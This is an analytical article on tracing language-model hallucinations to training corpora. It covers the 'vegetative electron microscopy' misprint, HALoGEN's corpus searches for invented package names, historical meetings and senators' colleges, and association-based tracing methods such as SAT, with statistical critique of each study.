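Searching smaller open corpora, as the developers of OLMoTrace did for a cutoff date, would be much easier. C4 is the obvious place to start because it consists of filtered pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 collection, and GPT-3 trained on collections from 2016 to 2019. If C4 contained the phrase surrounded by text about bacteriology, that would be direct evidence that the merged page was on the crawled web before GPT-3. If the phrase appeared in an abstract about nanoparticles, the Iranian papers would be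 the better explanation. Not finding the phrase would tell us little, since C4 is a small part of what GPT-3 could have seen. Snoswell and colleagues, Retraction Watch and Freethink don't report searching any open corpus for the phrase, although infini-gram's public service has an index of C4.

### Which papers came from models

Freethink wrote that the QUT team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory, but the team tested only whether models learned the phrase, not whether the phrase in the 22 papers came from a model. The evidence mostly points to translation as the source in those papers.

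The 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3, and the older models did not produce the phrase when tested. A Retraction Watch reader found another case from 2020, in the web version of an Iranian abstract but not in its PDF. GPT-3 became available to a limited group of users in mid-2020, so a model could in principle have produced the phrase, but a translation error is the simpler explanation because the same error had already happened twice.

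The chemist noticed the retracted ibuprofen paper, which dates from 2022, in November of that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, so ChatGPT cannot have written the paper. GPT-3 could have, but Nicholas Wise, a Cambridge researcher who investigates fraudulent papers, matched the paper to a Farsi advertisement on Telegram selling places on its author list. That suggests somebody wrote the text in Farsi and then translated it.

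For papers from 2023 onwards, the publication date cannot rule out that a language model inserted the phrase, and the authors' nationality is the most useful evidence. Researchers all over the world use the same few models. If models were inserting the phrase, it should appear in papers from many countries, but it appeared mostly in papers with Iranian authors. The February 2024 paper that Elsevier defended fits this pattern, because two of its authors were based in Iran, although its senior author worked in Scotland.

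MDPI's correction is further evidence. It replaced "vegetative" with "scanning", the word that the Farsi misprint would have displaced. A language model asked to describe how a material was examined would almost always write "scanning electron microscopy", because that phrase is far more common in scientific writing. The QUT team got the nonsense phrase by giving models the text of the 1950s papers, and did not report whether models also write it when drafting an ordinary methods section.

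Snoswell and colleagues suspected AI partly because the phrase became more frequent in the 2020s. Fraudulent papers also became more common, and their producers often reuse one another's text, so a single mistranslated paragraph could account for many later cases. Models may still have helped the phrase survive. An assistant asked to polish a translated manuscript may leave the strange term in because the term appeared in its training data. Nobody seems to have tested this either.

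The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* is suitably cautious about this explanation. Its editors write that researchers "reportedly" traced the phrase to training data and that the digitisation error was "allegedly" its origin.

### When the corpus also contains the correction

A web search for the phrase now returns many pages that mention it only to explain that it is meaningless. Retraction Watch reported on it in February 2025, and the QUT article followed in April. News sites then retold the story, including Gizmodo in *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*.

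This makes counts from different years hard to compare. The earliest known criticism of the phrase is the PubPeer comment of November 2022. Corpora collected before then, such as C4 and the Pile, should contain the phrase only where a writer or scanning software produced it by mistake. Later corpora also contain pages that discuss the mistake. The Common Crawl collections that Xu and colleagues indexed may already include the Retraction Watch report and the reactions to it. In newer Common Crawl collections, such as the one for October 2026, the reports may well outnumber the original errors.

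A researcher can sort the matches by reading the text around them. "Spore" or "cell wall" nearby suggests the 1950s scan, "nanoparticles" suggests a mistranslated paper, and "nonsense" or "Elsevier" suggests a news report. Infini-gram's search for nearby phrases can automate much of this sorting. Subtracting the pages that discuss the phrase leaves the number that use it as a real term, which a researcher can estimate roughly even when there are too many matches to read.

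The news reports also contain new mistakes. The Ukrainian article *Давня друкарська помилка інфікувала нейромережі* ("An old misprint infected neural networks", РБК-Україна) and the Vietnamese article *"Hóa thạch kỹ thuật số" gây bão giới khoa học* ("'Digital fossil' causes a storm in science", Soha) both say the papers were digitised in the 1950s, but that is when they were published, and journals were then still entirely on paper. A model trained on these pages could correctly explain that the phrase is nonsense and still give the wrong decade for the scan.

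The same problem affects the QUT team's test. A model trained after April 2025 has probably seen articles that quote the phrase beside passages from the 1959 paper. If it completes a snippet of that paper with the phrase, it may be repeating the scanning error or recalling the news story about it. Asking the model whether the method exists would not be enough, because it could answer correctly from the news and still use the phrase in a draft. A better test would be to ask it to write or edit a methods section. The newest models named in the published accounts are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so it is unknown whether models released in 2026 still make the mistake. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may be permanently embedded in AI systems, but tests of two later models are not enough to show this.

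Developers could delete every page that contains the phrase from their training data. Snoswell and colleagues object that this would also remove legitimate pages, including their own article. For a single phrase the loss would be trivial, and a model that had seen neither the error nor the correction would be unlikely to write it. A more serious limitation is that developers can only filter out errors they know about. Libraries and publishers have scanned a vast number of two-column pages like those in the 1959 paper, and most of the lines joined across columns in these scans are not odd enough for a reader to notice.

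## Invented packages, meetings and degrees checked against corpora

People noticed the wrong cutoff date and the nonsense phrase about microscopy by chance, and errors found that way may not be typical. Ravichander and colleagues collected false claims in bulk. They gave the 10,923 prompts of HALoGEN, their hallucination test, to 14 language models, automatically checked about 150,000 replies, and then searched training corpora for the sources of some of the errors. They released the study in January 2025, and it won an Outstanding Paper award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July.

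The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, five Llama models from Meta and OLMo 7B from Ai2. All are well behind the best models of 2026, so HALoGEN's error rates are out of date. The corpus searches are of more lasting interest, but they covered only some of the nine tasks.

| Task | Prompts | Checked against | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 1,085 | Python Package Index | Yes |
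| References that support a false claim | 1,780 | Semantic Scholar | No |
| Summaries of news articles | 1,278 | The article | In part |
| Simplified text | 1,000 | The original text | In part |
| Biographies | 682 | Wikipedia | No |
| Meetings between people who never overlapped | 1,500 | Their lifespans | Yes |
| Lists with too few members, such as two continents containing a "v" | 1,084 | A program | No |
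| Yes-or-no questions on primes, senators and flights | 1,500 | Known answers | Senators only |
| Counting questions | 1,014 | Word lists | No |

The checkers split each reply into small facts, such as one imported package or one statement in a summary. A reply's hallucination score is the share of its facts that the reference source doesn't support. A model's score on a task is the average over the prompts it answered. GPT-4 scored 3% on summaries and 86% on the yes-or-no questions.

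This average leaves out refusals, so a high score can come from very few errors. GPT-4 scored 100% on the meetings even though it treated only 3 of about 1,500 as real, because all three count as errors. The checker for meetings, summaries and simplified text is a language model. On samples of 100 cases, it agreed with human annotators 83%, 91% and 92% of the time, respectively.

### Finding documents that contain two names

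Ravichander and colleagues searched the corpora with WIMBD, a toolkit that Yanai Elazar, Ravichander and others presented in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). The toolkit counts things across a whole corpus, such as duplicate documents or the most common phrases, and uses the search engine Elasticsearch to find documents that contain given words.

Elasticsearch uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. To find documents that mention both Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, it finds the documents that appear on the lists for all four words, then checks that each first name comes directly before the right surname. The suffix array behind OLMoTrace is good at finding long exact phrases, but an inverted index makes it easier to check whether two names occur in the same document, as most of HALoGEN's tests require.

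Researchers still use WIMBD's index of Dolma. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used it to study the confidence that OLMo and OLMo 2 models express. But *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which counted strings in the same version of Dolma, notes that this version only approximates the mixture OLMo 2 was trained on. Even developers of open models change their data between releases, so an index of one model's training data can be only a proxy for the next model's.

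### Package names missing from the index

Python programs load other people's code with import statements. The checker for the programming task extracted the package names from these statements and looked each one up in the Python Package Index (PyPI), where developers publish packages, and then in Python's own documentation. If a name was in neither, the checker marked it as hallucinated. Apart from Alpaca, which imported only 29 packages, the models had hallucination rates between 2% and 7%.

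Ravichander and colleagues then searched for the names that eight of the models had invented, counting each name only once per model. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval calculated from their counts.

| Model | Corpus searched | Examples of names | Share found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | libp2p_swarm, azdevclient | 38% (28 of 73) | 28–50% |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | my_class, rest_framework | 43% (23 of 53) | 31–57% |
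| Llama-2-13B | C4 | reverselist, container | 45% (26 of 58) | 33–58% |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | linked_brushes, my_class | 51% (31 of 61) | 39–63% |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | your_module, win32com | 60% (18 of 30) | 42–75% |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | yourapp, moveit_commander | 72% (21 of 29) | 54–85% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | index_values, external_library | 42% (16 of 38) | 28–58% |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | old_module, geometry_msgs | 52% (13 of 25) | 33–70% |

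The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples. If a share p of n names occurs in the corpus, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. The intervals for OLMo and Llama-3-70B don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 38% and 72%.

The gap still doesn't show that Llama-3-70B copies more than OLMo, because only OLMo's row uses the model's own training data, and the other seven rows use proxy corpora. OLMo also has the lowest share, even though Dolma has about 18 times as many tokens as C4. If copying were the main source of invented names, Dolma should give the most matches, because it is the largest corpus and the only one that isn't a proxy.

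The kinds of names the models wrote are a likelier explanation. Ravichander and colleagues read the matching documents for five names from each model and found five reasons why a name that PyPI doesn't list appears in a corpus. They don't assign the names in their table to these reasons, but several of the names fit them.

- The name refers to a file in the programmer's own project. "Lambda_function" is the usual name of the main file in a small program for Amazon's cloud service.
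- PyPI lists the package under another name. Programs import the Django REST framework as "rest_framework", but PyPI calls it "djangorestframework".
- The package is out of date and its developers have withdrawn it.
- The name belongs to a class or function inside another package.
- The document contains a program in another language. A package called "libp2p-swarm" exists for Rust.

Many of these names are therefore real. The pywin32 package provides "win32com" and "pythoncom", and a program that imports them runs correctly on a Windows computer with pywin32 installed. The modules "moveit_commander" and "turtlebot3_msgs" belong to the Robot Operating System, which robotics developers usually install from elsewhere. Four of the five examples that Ravichander and colleagues list for Llama-3-70B are real modules, and the fifth, "yourapp", is a placeholder.

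The checker wrongly flags some real modules as invented, which raises the share of flagged names with a match because people write about real modules on the web. This probably affects the better models most. They invent fewer names, so real modules make up more of the names flagged. That could produce the rise in the share from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-70B without any change in how much the models copy.

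Deciding what counts as an invented package is similarly difficult in other studies. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the package names they recommended were invented. The figure would have been 32.3% without a correction for modules in the language's standard library, which users don't have to install. The strings that *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) counted as invented Go packages included "your package name", which a programmer would not mistake for a real package.

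A name can also be right in one place and wrong in another. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the security researcher Bar Lanyado found models repeatedly telling users to install "huggingface-cli", although the real package has a different name. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, which was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. An attacker could have put malicious code there, so the false name was dangerous wherever the models got it.

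*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a case that a corpus search might have cleared up. When asked for Python packages that work with the tools of a European weather forecasting centre, Llama-3.1-8B suggested two real packages along with "ecmwfr" and "pyeawr". The paper treats the last two as non-existent and argues that the model distinguished valid from invalid names poorly. But "ecmwfr" is a real R package. Ravichander and colleagues would count it as a repeated error taken out of context, while "pyeawr" looks like a fabrication. Errors in a single reply can have different origins, so a method that treats them alike may work on only some of them.

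### How often a made-up name would match anyway

Llama-2-7B wrote both "container" and "django_rest_framework_json_view", and the table counts a match for either one equally. "Container" is an ordinary English word that must appear many times in a web corpus the size of C4, mostly on pages unrelated to Python. Programming tutorials often use "my_class" as an example name. Both have a base rate close to 100%, as do "my_object" and "your_script", which a model might have written instead. A match for the long Django name is much more informative, since few people would arrive at it independently.

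Ravichander and colleagues did not measure a base rate. One could do so by recombining the parts of the invented names, then looking up the original and recombined names in infini-gram's public index of C4. For example, "linked_brushes" and "container_relationship" would give "linked_relationship" and "container_brushes", which no model wrote.

Suppose that a share b of the recombined names occurs in the corpus. Suppose also that the model took a share c of its invented names from the corpus, and that the others match only as often as the recombined ones. The share of invented names with a match is then

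o = c + (1 − c) × b, which gives c = (o − b) / (1 − b).

For Llama-3-70B, o is 0.72. If the base rate b were 40%, the model would have taken about 54% of the names from the corpus, and if b were 60%, about 31%. For OLMo, a base rate of 38% would account for every match. Without b, we can't work out from the table how many names the models copied.

The table also doesn't show why 45 of OLMo's 73 names had no match in Dolma. They may be fabrications, or the model may have garbled the names of suitable packages that Dolma does contain. Ravichander and colleagues tested package names only for Type B.

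A larger sample is available for such a test. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites a study in which 16 models made more than a million package recommendations, of which 19.7% were invented, with 205,474 distinct invented names. HALoGEN's table has 367 names across eight models, some of them listed under more than one model. With 205,474 names, the margin of error on the share of names with a match would be about 0.2 percentage points, and researchers could analyse distinctive names separately from generic ones.

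### Meetings that could not have happened

For the historical task, Ravichander and colleagues compiled a list of 400 well-known people, paired those whose lives did not overlap, and asked models about the "famous meeting" between them. One prompt concerned Nietzsche and Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born.

When prompted about Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani, Falcon 40B generated an account in which they wrote for the same television show in the early 1960s and later co-wrote a play called *Fun City*. Stefani was an Italian missionary who died in 1930, before Rivers was born. Rivers did co-write *Fun City*, but it opened on Broadway in 1972, not off Broadway in 1965 as in Falcon's account. A search for a meeting between the two women would presumably find nothing, although parts of the story come from real facts about Rivers.

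Ravichander and colleagues took 100 false meetings from each of OLMo, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. They counted a case as Type B if both names occurred in the same document. This is a generous test, since a list of famous Europeans could name both Nietzsche and Watt without suggesting that they met. Even so, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. This is good evidence that OLMo did not copy the stories, because they searched its own corpus, but it is weaker evidence for the two Llama models, because C4 is only a proxy for their training data.

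The outcome is not surprising, because the prompt falsely asserts that a famous meeting took place and the model only has to go along with it. Of about 1,500 such meetings, Llama-2-7B accepted 4, Llama-2-13B accepted 410 and Llama-2-70B accepted 1. Meta pretrained all three on the same data, so the contents of the corpus can't explain these differences. Post-training, which teaches a model when to refuse or correct the user, is a more plausible cause.

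Newer models still accept false premises of this kind. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that doesn't exist, and 16 accepted the premise. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a usage example and a security tip. In a similar test, MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, attributed another non-existent package to Microsoft. None of HALoGEN's three types covers a false claim that the user supplied. If the name "dotenv-vault-lite" didn't appear in the corpus, a search would label it a fabrication by the model, even though the testers invented it.

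No document is likely to state that Nietzsche never met Watt, so Ravichander and colleagues tested for Types A and C by looking for the dates that rule the meeting out. A case is Type A if the corpus gives both people's birth and death dates in documents that name them, and Type C if any of those dates is missing. Every case is Type A or Type C, and may also be Type B. A Type A label shows that the model could have worked out the answer by comparing dates, but not that it misremembered anything about a meeting.

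### Senators and their colleges

The 500 senator questions ask whether a given state ever had a US senator who attended a given college, and the correct answer is always no. The prompt tells the model to answer yes or no first and then, if yes, to name the senator. Mixtral, for example, answered yes for Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania and named John Breckinridge. Breckinridge represented Kentucky in the Senate, but he studied at the College of William & Mary.

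Ravichander and colleagues analysed 500 wrong answers from OLMo and the five Llama models. They took each senator's real college from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and applied these tests.

- Type A applies if the corpus contains a Wikipedia article that gives the right college.
- Type B applies if the senator and the wrong college occur together, and at least one in a sample of ten such documents states that the senator went there.
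- Type C applies if the senator's name never occurs in a document with either the right college or the wrong one.

For the Llama models, they found that C4 commonly contained the right college, which makes these errors Type A.

Senators have Wikipedia articles, however, so the corpus would often contain the right college whether or not the model made a mistake. A useful comparison would be with senators whose colleges the model gets right. If C4 contains their articles just as often, the presence of an article doesn't help explain the errors.

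It is also unclear whether the models misremembered the senators' education. A model that begins with "yes" then has to name somebody, and a well-known senator from the right state is the obvious candidate. Ravichander and colleagues took these questions from earlier work on how models invent support for a wrong answer they have already given. Asking Mixtral directly where Breckinridge studied would help. If it answered William & Mary, it would have failed to use the fact rather than misremembered it.

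The sample of ten makes Type B hard to detect. If 1% of the documents that mention a senator and a college state the false claim, a random sample of ten has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including one. At 5%, the chance is only about 40%. Some repeated errors will go unnoticed, especially for famous senators and colleges that appear together in thousands of documents.

### Errors in rewriting a supplied text

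In summarisation, the input contains the facts the model needs. Llama-3-8B was asked to summarise a news item about Bob Barker's return to the game show *The Price Is Right*, but it described the reviews of the Netflix series *Daredevil* instead.

Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements from the models that did best at summarising. In 83 of them, the model had misread or muddled the article, often by naming the wrong person or thing (95% interval 74% to 89%). The other 17 added information that wasn't in the article, and 11 of these came from OLMo. Searching training data can't explain most of these errors, because the text that the model got wrong was in the prompt.

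The outside facts that OLMo added were better suited to tracing. Of another 50 OLMo errors, 23 added outside information, and 20 of those contained a fact specific enough to look up. Ravichander and colleagues sampled ten relevant documents from the training data for each fact and found no support for any of them. This suggests that OLMo made the facts up, although the small samples have the same weakness as in the senator test.

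The analysis covered another 100 unsupported statements from text simplification. Of these, 49% added something, 49% replaced something and 7% left something out in a way that made the result false. The figures total more than 100% because one statement can contain several kinds of error. Of the 49 statements with an invented term that could be checked, 32 (65.3%) contained a term that also occurs in the pretraining data.

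That result is very weak evidence about copying, because this test is even looser than the one for package names. If a model adds "in Paris" to a sentence about a conference in Lyon, any large corpus will contain "Paris".

### One false claim under two tests

The labels mean different things in different tasks, as the table shows.

| Task | Type A: correct fact present | Type B: false fact present | Type C: neither present |
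|---|---|---|---|
| Package names | Not tested | The name occurs anywhere | Not tested |
| Meetings | All birth and death dates occur with the names | Both names share a document | At least one date is missing |
| Senators | A Wikipedia article gives the right college | A sampled document states the false claim | The name never occurs with either college |
| Simplified text | Not tested | The invented term occurs anywhere | Not tested |

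The label for Mixtral's claim about Breckinridge depends heavily on the test. The meeting test fits this claim if the University of Pennsylvania replaces the second person and the college Breckinridge really attended replaces the dates. A library catalogue might list Breckinridge's letters on the same page as a history of the University of Pennsylvania, which would put the two names in one document without stating that he studied there. The next table shows which labels the claim would receive in four possible corpora.

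| The corpus contains | Meeting test | Senator test |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue and a Wikipedia article naming William & Mary | A and B | A |
| The catalogue and a county history naming William & Mary | A and B | No label |
| Only the catalogue | B and C | No label |
| Neither the names together nor his real college | C | C |

In the first corpus, the meeting test counts the claim as partly a repeated error, but the senator test does not. In the second, the senator test has no label for a claim whose correction appears outside Wikipedia. In the third, the meeting test labels the claim both a repeated error and a fabrication, a combination that the general definition of Type C rules out. The tests agree only when the corpus contains nothing relevant.

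The percentages from different tasks therefore can't be added up or averaged into a share of errors that models copy. The 72% for package names covers strings that occur anywhere in the corpora, while few meetings are Type B because the two names seldom appear on the same page. If Ravichander and colleagues had searched for each person's name separately, as they did for packages, nearly every meeting would have been Type B, because most famous people surely appear somewhere in the corpora.

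### Later use of the categories

Researchers have reused HALoGEN's prompts more readily than its method for tracing errors to their origins. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) used the six of its nine tasks in which a program, rather than a language model, decides which part of a reply is false. It then traced the errors differently, by looking for associations between words.

Some researchers reject the definition behind the three types. They use "hallucination" only for output that departs from what the model learned in training, whether or not it is true. On that view, a model that accurately repeats a false claim from a web page it was trained on hasn't hallucinated, so Type B would not belong in the scheme. Calling all three types false claims avoids this dispute, but it doesn't settle how to recognise each type.

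Work on package names has focused on how often newer models invent them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reran prompts from a 2024 study on recent models and found less variation between models but a continuing danger. Attackers can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for developers to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. Defending against this requires only a list of valid names. Tracing the source of invented names matters more to model developers who want to remove the cause from the training data.

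Ravichander and colleagues suggest that errors with different origins need different remedies. Letting a model look up facts could help with obscure subjects, but only if its source has the answer. If it doesn't, they think training the model to express uncertainty may work better. Matching remedies to errors would require the causal tests they call for in future work.

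## False answers built from associations in true text

Ravichander and colleagues found that C4 often contained a senator's real college even when a model named the wrong one, but a corpus search can't show why the model failed to use it. One explanation is that models answer from associations between words, and true text can teach them associations that lead to false answers.

Yiyou Sun and colleagues set out this account in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* in April 2025. In their main example, OLMo-7B was asked about a successful singer born in New York and named singers born elsewhere. Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" made the model more likely to answer "Elton John".

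Elton John was born near London. He wrote songs for *The Lion King*, so many accurate pages mention him and the film. The model can claim that he comes from New York even if no document says so. If anything, the added sentence should make him a less likely answer, since he is unlikely to have missed the film.

A model writes a name one token at a time. Once the text reads "He is El", it can continue with "ton John" or with "vis Crespo". Elvis Crespo, a merengue singer, really was born in New York. Sun and colleagues argue that the model answers falsely when the rest of the text is more strongly associated with the false answer than with the true one.

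### Scoring a trigger

The words that prompt an answer form a subsequence, which is what remains of a text after someone deletes any number of tokens and keeps the rest in order. In "The successful singer was born in New York", the words "singer", "New" and "York" form a subsequence even though other words separate them. "York" followed by "singer" is not a subsequence, because the words are in the wrong order. OLMoTrace matches only unbroken runs of words, so it would miss a connection between "Lion King" in one paragraph of a page and "Elton John" in another.

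The association score measures how much more often an output o appears when the prompt contains the trigger s:

score(o, s) = ln [ P(o in the output | s in the prompt) / P(o in the output) ].

As a made-up example, suppose OLMo writes "Elton John" in 0.1% of all its replies and in 5% of its replies to prompts that mention the Lion King. The ratio is 50, so the score is ln 50, or about 3.9. A trigger that makes no difference scores 0, and one that halves the probability scores about −0.7. Linguists use the same formula, called pointwise mutual information, to measure how strongly two words are associated.

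### Adding the scores together

Under certain assumptions, the scores of all the subsequences in a prompt add up:

ln P(o | whole prompt) = ln P(o) + the sum of score(o, s) over every subsequence s in the prompt.

If "singer" alone raises the probability of "Elton John" from 0.1% to 1%, its score is ln 10, or 2.3. Adding the Lion King's score of 3.9 gives 6.2. The logarithm of the original 0.1% is −6.9, so the total is −0.7, or a probability of 50%. Adding the two scores is the same as multiplying the original probability by 10 and then by 50.

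The formula requires the subsequences to occur independently of one another, both in prompts generally and in the prompts that lead to the output o. Real prompts don't satisfy this. Any prompt that contains "Lion King" also contains "Lion", so the formula counts the same evidence more than once. If the probability of "Elton John" is 50% and the word "successful" triples it, the formula gives 150%, which is impossible.

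Sun and colleagues defend the assumption by proving that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can represent different subsequences almost separately. In their construction, one layer detects pairs of tokens, and each further layer joins shorter combinations into longer ones. But they choose the network's parameters by hand, so the proof doesn't show that trained transformers do this. Even if they did, that wouldn't make words independent in the text people write.

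As a further simplification, the formula assumes that the true and false answers are about equally common overall, so that only the associations matter. But Elton John is far more famous than Elvis Crespo. If John's name were 100 times as common in the model's replies, it would start with an advantage of ln 100, or about 4.6, more than the illustrative score for the Lion King. The formula is therefore better as a description of competing influences than as a way to calculate a probability.

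### Why common combinations win

OLMo-7B has about 7 billion parameters and trained on trillions of tokens, so it can't store every passage. Sun and colleagues argue that it has to rely on parts of the context, and that training favours the parts that occur often. For a simplified transformer, they derive an upper limit on how strongly training corrects an association. The limit is proportional to

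(share of training texts that contain the trigger) × (gap between the model's predicted probability and the real frequency of the next token).

If a trigger occurs in one text in a thousand and the gap is 20 percentage points, the product of the frequency and the gap is 0.0002. If a trigger occurs in one text in ten million and the gap is 90 points, the product is 0.00000009. The second association is much further from correct, but the limit on its correction is over 2,000 times lower. A model would therefore learn that "Lion King" goes with "Elton John" long before it learned which singers with names starting with "El" were born in New York.

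Even a weak association can produce a false answer. When the associations with the true and false answers are about equally weak, the outcome depends on chance, because models usually choose at random among probable tokens. Sun and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o giving wrong answers to a question about a rare fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that pretraining would produce errors even if the corpus contained none, partly because some facts appear only once.

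### Finding the trigger behind a false answer

A prompt of 30 tokens has more than a billion subsequences, so testing them all is impractical. The tracing algorithm, SAT, narrows the search in three steps.

1. It creates 512 variants of the prompt by replacing randomly chosen tokens with similar ones. "Born" might become "died" or "founded", and "before" might become "after". The model answers each variant, and the program records whether the false answer appears.
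2. It scores each single token of the original prompt by how much more often the false answer appears when that token is present, and keeps the best 20.
3. It extends each of these by one more token from the prompt, scores the new combinations, and again keeps the best 20. It repeats this step up to a maximum length, or until the scores stop improving.

The program never considers more than a few hundred combinations at a time, but it identifies long triggers from little evidence. If it replaced half the tokens in each of the 512 variants, a five-token trigger would survive in only about 16 of them, and a nine-token trigger in about one.

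The researchers also tried the approach on GPT-4o, whose training data is undisclosed. They asked it to summarise a paper from October 2014, given only the paper's web address on a preprint server. GPT-4o described a different paper, which introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. The trigger consisted of pieces of the address, including the digits "141" for the year and part of the month. The Adam paper appeared in December 2014, so its address contains the same digits. GPT-4o still named Adam when nearly everything in the prompt except the trigger was random text.

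### Comparison with standard attribution methods

To test a trigger, the researchers kept its tokens in order, inserted other tokens among them until the prompt had its original length, and counted how often the model still gave the false answer. They tested each trigger in 100 new prompts, 25 for each of four ways of filling the gaps. These used random tokens, the older language model BERT, GPT-4o-mini, and ChatGPT, which wrote new sentences around the trigger.

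The experiments used 100 prompts from each of seven sets in HALoGEN and tested OLMo-7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison was with four established attribution methods, which rate how important each token in a single prompt is. One uses the network's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. LIME removes tokens at random and fits a simple formula to the effects. Gradient-SHAP measures how sensitive the answer is to each token, and ReAgent replaces tokens and tracks the answer's probability.

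The table shows how often (%) the false answer returned when each method could keep half the tokens. The "standard" columns give the best of the four methods for each task.

| Task | Llama-70B, standard | Llama-70B, SAT | OLMo-7B, standard | OLMo-7B, SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages | 34.0 | 47.5 | 33.5 | 39.7 |
| Biographies | 4.9 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| Lists with too few members | 6.1 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 57.6 |
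| Prime numbers | 39.3 | 70.4 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| Senators | 11.1 | 42.9 | 13.7 | 30.1 |
| Counting questions | 58.4 | 86.8 | 64.1 | 75.5 |
| References | 14.7 | 30.1 | 27.4 | 48.4 |
| Average of the best single method | 19.8 | 46.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |

SAT did better on every task. Its rate was more than twice that of the second-best method for Llama and about one and a half times as high for OLMo, though Sun and colleagues describe it as more than twice as high without limiting the claim to Llama. The test favored SAT, which looks for triggers that bring the error back in varied contexts, almost exactly what the test measures. The other methods try to explain a single answer.

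Some of the high rates probably reflect how common the outputs are in general. When Llama-70B was asked how many planets have an "l" in their name, its list included Neptune, although none of them do. The trigger was "planets", "contains" and "letter". In one new context, the model listed seven of the eight planets, and the test counted this as the same error because Neptune was among them. Almost any question about planets could produce the same result. The association score corrects for this by dividing by the overall probability of the output, but the test does not.

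The researchers also chose the 100 prompts in each set that most often produced the same false answer when repeated. This is reasonable for testing a tracing method, but it excludes errors that change from one attempt to the next, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all false claims comes from strong associations.

### Checking the triggers against Dolma

If training text creates these associations, the false answer should often accompany its trigger in the corpus. For each pair, the researchers calculated

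(documents that contain the trigger and the false answer) / (documents that contain the trigger)

across about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each from a version of Dolma. If 10,000 documents contained a trigger and 500 of them also contained the false answer, the share would be 5%. They compared this share with how often the false answer returned in OLMo's replies and found a correlation of 0.72.

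This is the paper's best evidence for its explanation, because it uses the model's own pretraining data. A correlation of 0.72 means the shares in Dolma account for about half the variation in the rates (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Common words could produce much of this correlation, though. Neptune, for example, appears in many documents and replies about planets, whether or not the replies are wrong.

The check also leaves out the true answer. If the account is right, "ton John" should follow its trigger more often than "vis Crespo" follows the words about New York. The same count could test this for every prompt with a known right answer.

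### Changing the frequency of true statements

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested the cause directly. They invented 50 pairs of people, with each pair sharing four facts and differing in a fifth, and trained three small models further on text about them. They varied how much more often the text linked one of the shared facts to one person than to the other. The fact was true of both people, so only its frequency differed.

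The more uneven the training, the more the models favoured the person whom the text had connected with the fact more often. Between the most even and most uneven exposure, the preference score rose from 0.013 to 0.564 for Ministral-3, from 0.028 to 0.232 for Qwen2.5, and from 0.002 to 0.064 for Llama-3.2. The score is a difference in log probability per token, so 0.564 changes the relative probability of the two names by a factor of about 1.8 per token, and 0.064 by only 1.07. The experiment shows that true text can push a model towards the wrong person, but the size of the effect in ordinary pretraining is unknown because the researchers adjusted only the last four layers of already pretrained models.

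Tong and colleagues also gave a model questions about pairs of similar scientists and neutralised one keyword at a time, such as an award or a university. The keywords mattered about as much in the 612 correct answers as in the 454 wrong ones, with average effects of 0.500 and 0.453. A strong trigger is therefore not enough to explain a false claim, because a true claim may have one too. Sun and colleagues tested SAT only on false answers, so they did not make this comparison.

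The other problem is with adding up the scores, because the effect of one keyword often depended on which others were present. Combinations of three or more keywords accounted for 28.5% of these interactions in the correct answers. Wrong answers differed mainly in having more pairs of keywords with opposing effects (19.3%, compared with 13.7% in correct answers). This fits the idea that associations compete.

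### Newer models that know the facts

The scientist questions come from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Each gives two names and a description that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. The researchers put 2,925 of these questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two reasoning levels, without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

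The models also answered separate questions about the two deciding facts. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred when the model had answered both questions correctly. Missing knowledge still mattered. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 6% of cases where it knew both facts and 37% of cases where it was missing at least one. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings.

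Every model made fewer errors on the 61% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame alone doesn't explain the mistakes. Hu and colleagues suggest that the associations are more specific, such as between a scientist and a particular award. They measured fame by the length, views and links of Wikipedia pages. They had no access to the training data, so they could not count how often a scientist and an award appear together in it. Several researchers worked on both 2026 papers, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

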